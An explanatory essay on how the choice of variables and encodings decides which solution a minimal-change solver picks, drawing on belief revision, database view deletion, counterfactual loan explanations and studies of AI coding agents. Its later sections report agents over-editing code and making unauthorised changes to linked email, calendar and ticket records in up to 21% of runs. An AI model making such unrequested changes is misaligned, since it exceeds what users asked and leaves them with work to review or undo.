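Suppose a task has four yes-or-no variables. At the start, z is true and x, y and w are false. The author asks for a state in which x is true, or both y and w are. Flipping x changes one variable, and flipping y and w changes two. Now the solver adds t1, which always equals x, and t2, which is true exactly when x and z are both true. Because z is true, flipping x also flips t1 and t2, so it changes three variables. Flipping y and w still changes two, so it is now the minimal solution.

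The ranking depends on details unrelated to the request. If z had been false, flipping x would not have changed t2, and the two solutions would have tied at two changes each. They would also have tied, at three changes each, if the solver had added a variable for "y and w". Miller, a philosopher, invented "Minnesotan" weather, but solvers routinely add variables like t2.

A designer can avoid the problem by keeping a list of the author's original variables and counting changes only in those. This works well if the list stays with the task. If the task passes through several programs without it, the last one may receive x and t1 as columns 17 and 52, with nothing to show which was the original. It can still detect that the two columns always agree and ignore one of them, and for x and t1 it doesn't matter which.

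The choice of which variables to keep does matter for the staircase lamp. Any two of the lower switch, the upper switch and the lamp determine the third, so a program that removes redundant variables can keep any pair. Vladimir Lifschitz, a computer scientist who works on logic, addressed this choice explicitly in his research on reasoning about actions. A program that predicts the effects of an action has to assume that most facts persist unless something changes them. Lifschitz proposed applying this assumption only to a selected set of facts, called the frame, and deriving the other facts from those.

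If the frame contains the two switches, the program predicts that flipping the lower switch turns the lamp off and leaves the upper switch where it was. If the frame contains the lower switch and the lamp, the program predicts that the lamp stays on and the upper switch moves by itself. Anyone who knows how a staircase is wired will prefer the first frame, whatever they want from the lamp, so causal knowledge can be enough to choose a frame for prediction. It helps less when a solver has to decide what to do, because the person who asked for the lower switch to be down may have wanted the light to stay on.

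### Who chose the variables, and why

A variable that the author added to express a concern, such as a field for allergies in a hospital's meal orders, is good evidence of what the author cares about. Variables that a programmer chose to save space or time, such as the 40 copies of the address, are weak evidence, though not worthless, since people seldom keep storing facts that nobody uses. Variables like t1 and t2 reflect only the judgment of the solver's designer, who may know nothing about the author.

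Database researchers have long had to choose between these kinds of variable. A program that repairs an inconsistent database usually looks for a consistent one that differs from it as little as possible, which can mean the fewest altered cells or the fewest deleted rows. A related problem concerns views, which are tables that a database computes from its stored tables. Buneman, Khanna and Tan, in *On Propagation of Deletions and Annotations Through Views*, note that most people use a database through views. To remove a row from a view, a program has to find stored rows whose deletion makes it disappear. The program can minimise either the number of stored rows it deletes or the number of other rows that disappear from the view.

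Buneman and colleagues give an example in which one table lists the groups each user belongs to and another lists the files shared with each group. The view shows which files each user can read. Adding a third table, of active accounts, makes the two measures disagree. Suppose Ann should no longer be able to read the payroll file, which is shared with two of her groups, Finance and Managers. Finance has three other members and Managers has four, and Ann is the only person in both. Each of these groups also has one file of its own. Her third group, All Staff, has 20 other files.

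| Way to stop Ann reading the payroll file | Stored rows deleted | Other permissions lost |
|---|---|---|
| Delete her account | 1 | 22 |
| Take her out of Finance and Managers | 2 | 2 |
| Stop sharing the file with both groups | 2 | 7 |

Counting stored rows favours deleting Ann's account, which would leave her unable to work, while counting permissions favours taking her out of the two groups. The permission count seems closer to what the office cares about, because somebody designed the view to show who can read what. But it gives the same weight to losing access to the budget as to losing access to the canteen menu. And if the seven colleagues should never have had access to the payroll file, the change in the last row of the table is an improvement.

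Buneman and colleagues call both measures natural and study how hard they are to compute. Deciding whether a permission can be removed without any side effect is NP-hard even with only the tables of groups and shared files, meaning no known method is fast in every large case. A designer may therefore choose a measure partly because it is faster to compute.

Lenders who explain why they refused a loan face a similar choice. A counterfactual explanation tells the applicant what would have led to a different decision, such as "had you earned $5,000 more, we would have approved the loan". The usual method looks for the smallest change in the applicant's data that reverses the decision. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that this requires a common scale for features such as income and years in a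 job. Lenders typically base the scale on the spread of values in their own data, so one lender might treat $5,000 of annual income as equivalent to a year of employment, while another might treat $10,000 that way.

Suppose an applicant would qualify either by earning $7,500 more or by staying in her job for another year. The extra income is equivalent to 1.5 years of employment on the first lender's scale, so waiting is the smaller change, but to 0.75 years on the second's, so earning more is. Neither scale measures which is easier for her. She may also be unable to make the second lender's change, because a better-paid job would reset her length of employment to zero.

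The party that made the decision also sets the scale here, and it may have interests of its own. Barocas and colleagues warn that lenders can use such unstated choices to their own advantage. They suggest that the sensible unit would be something like the money, effort or time a change would require of the applicant. But these amounts differ from person to person, and to estimate them a lender might want to know about an applicant's health, family and plans. Gathering that information would invade the privacy of the person the explanation is meant to help. The best scale also depends on what the explanation is for. If the aim is to justify the refusal, the applicant may most need to hear about the facts she can't change.

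*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) describes the ideal explanation as one that changes values as little as possible, but adds that the right distance measure depends on the case and that several different explanations will often be more informative than one. With several, the applicant can weigh the changes herself. A minimal-change solver can give the task's author the same choice if it can show a short list of solutions before it acts.

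### What the wording of a statement can reveal

How people write something down can also carry information that its logical content lacks. Many theories of belief revision treat an agent's beliefs as a set that includes everything that follows from them. An alternative, which the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson helped develop, uses a belief base, which contains only the sentences the agent holds explicitly. On this approach, two belief bases with the same logical content can still convey different things, and a method that treats them alike loses the difference.

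Binnewies, Zhuang and colleagues (2017), in *Syntax-Preserving Belief Change Operators for Logic Programs*, give the example of someone driving to San Francisco to see the New Year fireworks. The driver believes that there will be no fog and that the city will cancel the fireworks if there is fog. Then the forecast predicts heavy fog. One existing method for revising such beliefs leaves the driver undecided about whether the fireworks will take place, because it considers only which situations the beliefs jointly allow. The belief that there will be no fog already excludes every situation that the cancellation rule excludes, so the method loses the rule. Methods that keep track of the individual rules can retain it.

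The example counts against requiring that equivalent encodings always give the same result. That requirement prevents arbitrary details of how a task is stored from affecting a solver's result, but it also discards whatever the author expressed through the choice of encoding.

Delgrande and Peppas, in *Incorporating Relevance in Epistemic States in Belief Revision*, draw a more cautious conclusion from a similar case. Suppose an agent believes that Alice and Bob were both at a party, and then learns that Alice wasn't there. The agent should still believe that Bob was there if the two are strangers, but not if they are a couple who go everywhere together. Adding "Alice was there if and only if Bob was" to record this connection would add no logical content, because it already follows from the belief that both were there.

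Writing "Alice was there" and "Bob was there" as separate sentences may be some evidence that the two facts are unrelated, while combining them as "Alice and Bob were there" may suggest that they are related. But people also combine sentences just to save typing. Delgrande and Peppas therefore have the designer state explicitly which facts are independent of which others, and under what conditions. The designer can base these statements on knowledge of the subject, a causal model, or the way someone has organised the information. If the designer omits one, the program has less guidance.

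The shop could use a statement like this to say that a customer's present address is independent of where earlier parcels went. A program that learns the new address would then leave the 40 old rows unchanged. To write such statements, the designer has to list everything that belongs to a subject. For a person's phone, Delgrande and Peppas mention its colour, make and battery level. The statements also express only which things are connected. An agent can know that Bob's attendance is independent of Alice's without knowing whether the host wants either of them there.

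### Unrequested edits to computer code

Programmers write code partly for other people to read, so the form of a program should reflect its authors' concerns better than the layout of most databases does. Recent studies of AI coding tools offer some evidence on this. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) put one or two small errors into each of 400 short Python functions, so that they knew the smallest repair in advance. They measured how many tokens (the words and symbols of the code) a model changed beyond that repair, relative to the length of the function. To fix one error that needed a single changed line, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60. Its version and the one-line repair passed the same five tests.

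Three experienced developers also compared 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing where they came from. Where they reached a decision, they found the repair with fewer excess changes easier to review in 94.8% of cases and more faithful to the original in 96.9%. This is good evidence that a simple count can match human judgment when people wrote the material and the task is a small repair. The faithfulness result is less surprising, because asking which repair is more faithful is close to asking which one changed less. The developers were also judging other people's code, so they could not say what its authors had wanted. The measure also ignores comments and formatting, which some authors care about.

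Asking the models to keep as much of the original code as possible lowered the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 and raised the share of repairs that passed the tests by 2.3 percentage points. Seeing the code had not been enough to make the models preserve it, but telling them plainly that the author wanted it preserved helped.

Larger tasks leave more room for disagreement about what to count. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) studied 7,660 successful solutions by agents using 18 models. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of Python tasks, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developers had. The ratio was 1.09 excluding test files and 0.86 counting only program code, so by the last count the median model changed fewer lines than the developers.

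Much of the difference comes from tests that the agents added without being asked. When Goel and colleagues put artificial bugs into the code, these new tests caught 68.1% of them, compared with 45.6% for the existing tests in the same files. Many developers would welcome such tests and others would object to having more code to review and maintain, but the number of added lines is the same whichever the developer prefers.

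Goel and colleagues also tried to measure necessity instead of size. They undid each block of changed code separately and checked whether the solution still worked. A patch is minimal in this sense if undoing any one block makes the solution fail, so the result depends on what counts as working.

| A block of code counts as needed if undoing it … | Agents: average share needed | Developers: average share needed |
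|---|---|---|
| makes the task's tests fail | 88.7% | 86.4% |
| makes the tests fail, or removes behaviour that the developer's solution also has | 92.5% | 97.0% |
| makes the tests fail, or changes behaviour in any way the researchers detected | 97.8% | 97.0% |

Agents do better by the first and third standards. Developers do better by the second because it uses their own solutions as the model. Any developer's block that visibly affects behaviour counts as needed, while an agent's block has to produce the behaviour the developer chose. That may be the right standard if the developer knew what the project required, but it relies on a person's judgment, which the first standard was meant to avoid.

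An experiment with automatic pruning shows the risk of relying on tests alone. A program undid every block it could without making the agent's own tests or the project's existing tests fail. It removed 67.3% of the unneeded code, as judged by the second standard in the table, but more than half of what it removed was needed. About 11% of the pruned solutions no longer solved the task. Most of the wrongly removed code produced behaviour that none of the available tests covered, so the program treated it as unneeded.

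### Comparing databases before and after

Other researchers check agents by examining the final state of the database. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) uses 507 business cases, such as returns and insurance claims, and compares the final database in each with a correct version prepared in advance. Duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects count as side effects. Such a comparison can find errors that a user would miss. In a case from *OfficePrism* (2026), an agent picked the right email account and tool, and everything visible to the user looked correct, but a stored field had the wrong type.

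Whether such an error matters depends on what happens to the field later. For example, if a program stores the number 5 as text, another program may convert it without trouble or may leave the customer out of a mailing. The comparison shows one changed field in both cases.

In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, the benchmark of office tasks with a list of authorised changes, agents made unauthorised changes in 21.0% of runs when related records were spread across email, calendar and tickets, and in 9.4% when the target was largely isolated. The groups of tasks may differ in other ways, but the pattern fits the designers' observation that many models treat a link between two records as permission to change both. A link between an email and a ticket shows that somebody thought they were related, but not that the user wants both changed.

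Like the factory's carbon dioxide, the hospital's allergy field doesn't show which changes are good, even though its author chose it with care. Entering "peanuts" for a patient who is allergic to them and deleting that entry each change one cell, so they have the same Hamming distance. In an emergency, though, the first change could save the patient's life and the second could end it. The current entry is a guide to which changes are good only if someone has kept it up to date. Attempts to infer people's preferences from the state of a room rely on the same assumption.

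A designer could add a rule that entries may appear but never disappear. This would protect the patient in most cases but would also keep a mistaken entry forever. A correct version prepared in advance avoids this problem because it specifies the right value for every field. But whoever prepares it has already decided what the author wants in that case, so the solver no longer needs a minimal-change rule.

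### A test with equivalent encodings

Researchers could measure how much a representation reveals about its author. Zhu and colleagues' study came close, but its developers judged repairs against only one encoding of code. Goel and colleagues have prepared 80 blocks of code for people to label as required or excessive, but have left the labelling to later work.

A more direct test would start with people who have set a real task, such as a timetable to repair or a set of records to correct. For each task, researchers would write several encodings and have a program check that every solution in one corresponds to exactly one solution in each of the others. One encoding would use the author's variables, another would store some facts more than once, and another would include helper variables. They would then find the minimal solution in each encoding and keep the tasks where these solutions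 differ.

The author would rank the solutions from descriptions in ordinary language, without seeing the encodings or the number of changes. For the shop's database, the manager would choose between sending the parcels to Bristol and sending them to Leeds. The list should also include a sensible solution that is not minimal under any encoding. If authors often prefer that solution, the problem is counting changes rather than the choice of variables.

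Where two encodings favour different solutions, an uninformative encoding would match the author's preference about half the time. If the author's own encoding matched it 65% of the time, a test with about 85 independent tasks would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference from 50%. Researchers should record beforehand why each variable is in the task, so that they can compare variables that express a concern with variables chosen for storage. They should also include authors who inherited their database, since those who designed their own may prefer its minimal solutions only because they are used to thinking in its terms.

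A second version could ask a language model to predict the author's ranking from the task, once with the original column names and once with names like x17. If the predictions were much worse without the original names, most of the evidence about the author would be in those names, which a solver that only counts changed cells doesn't use.
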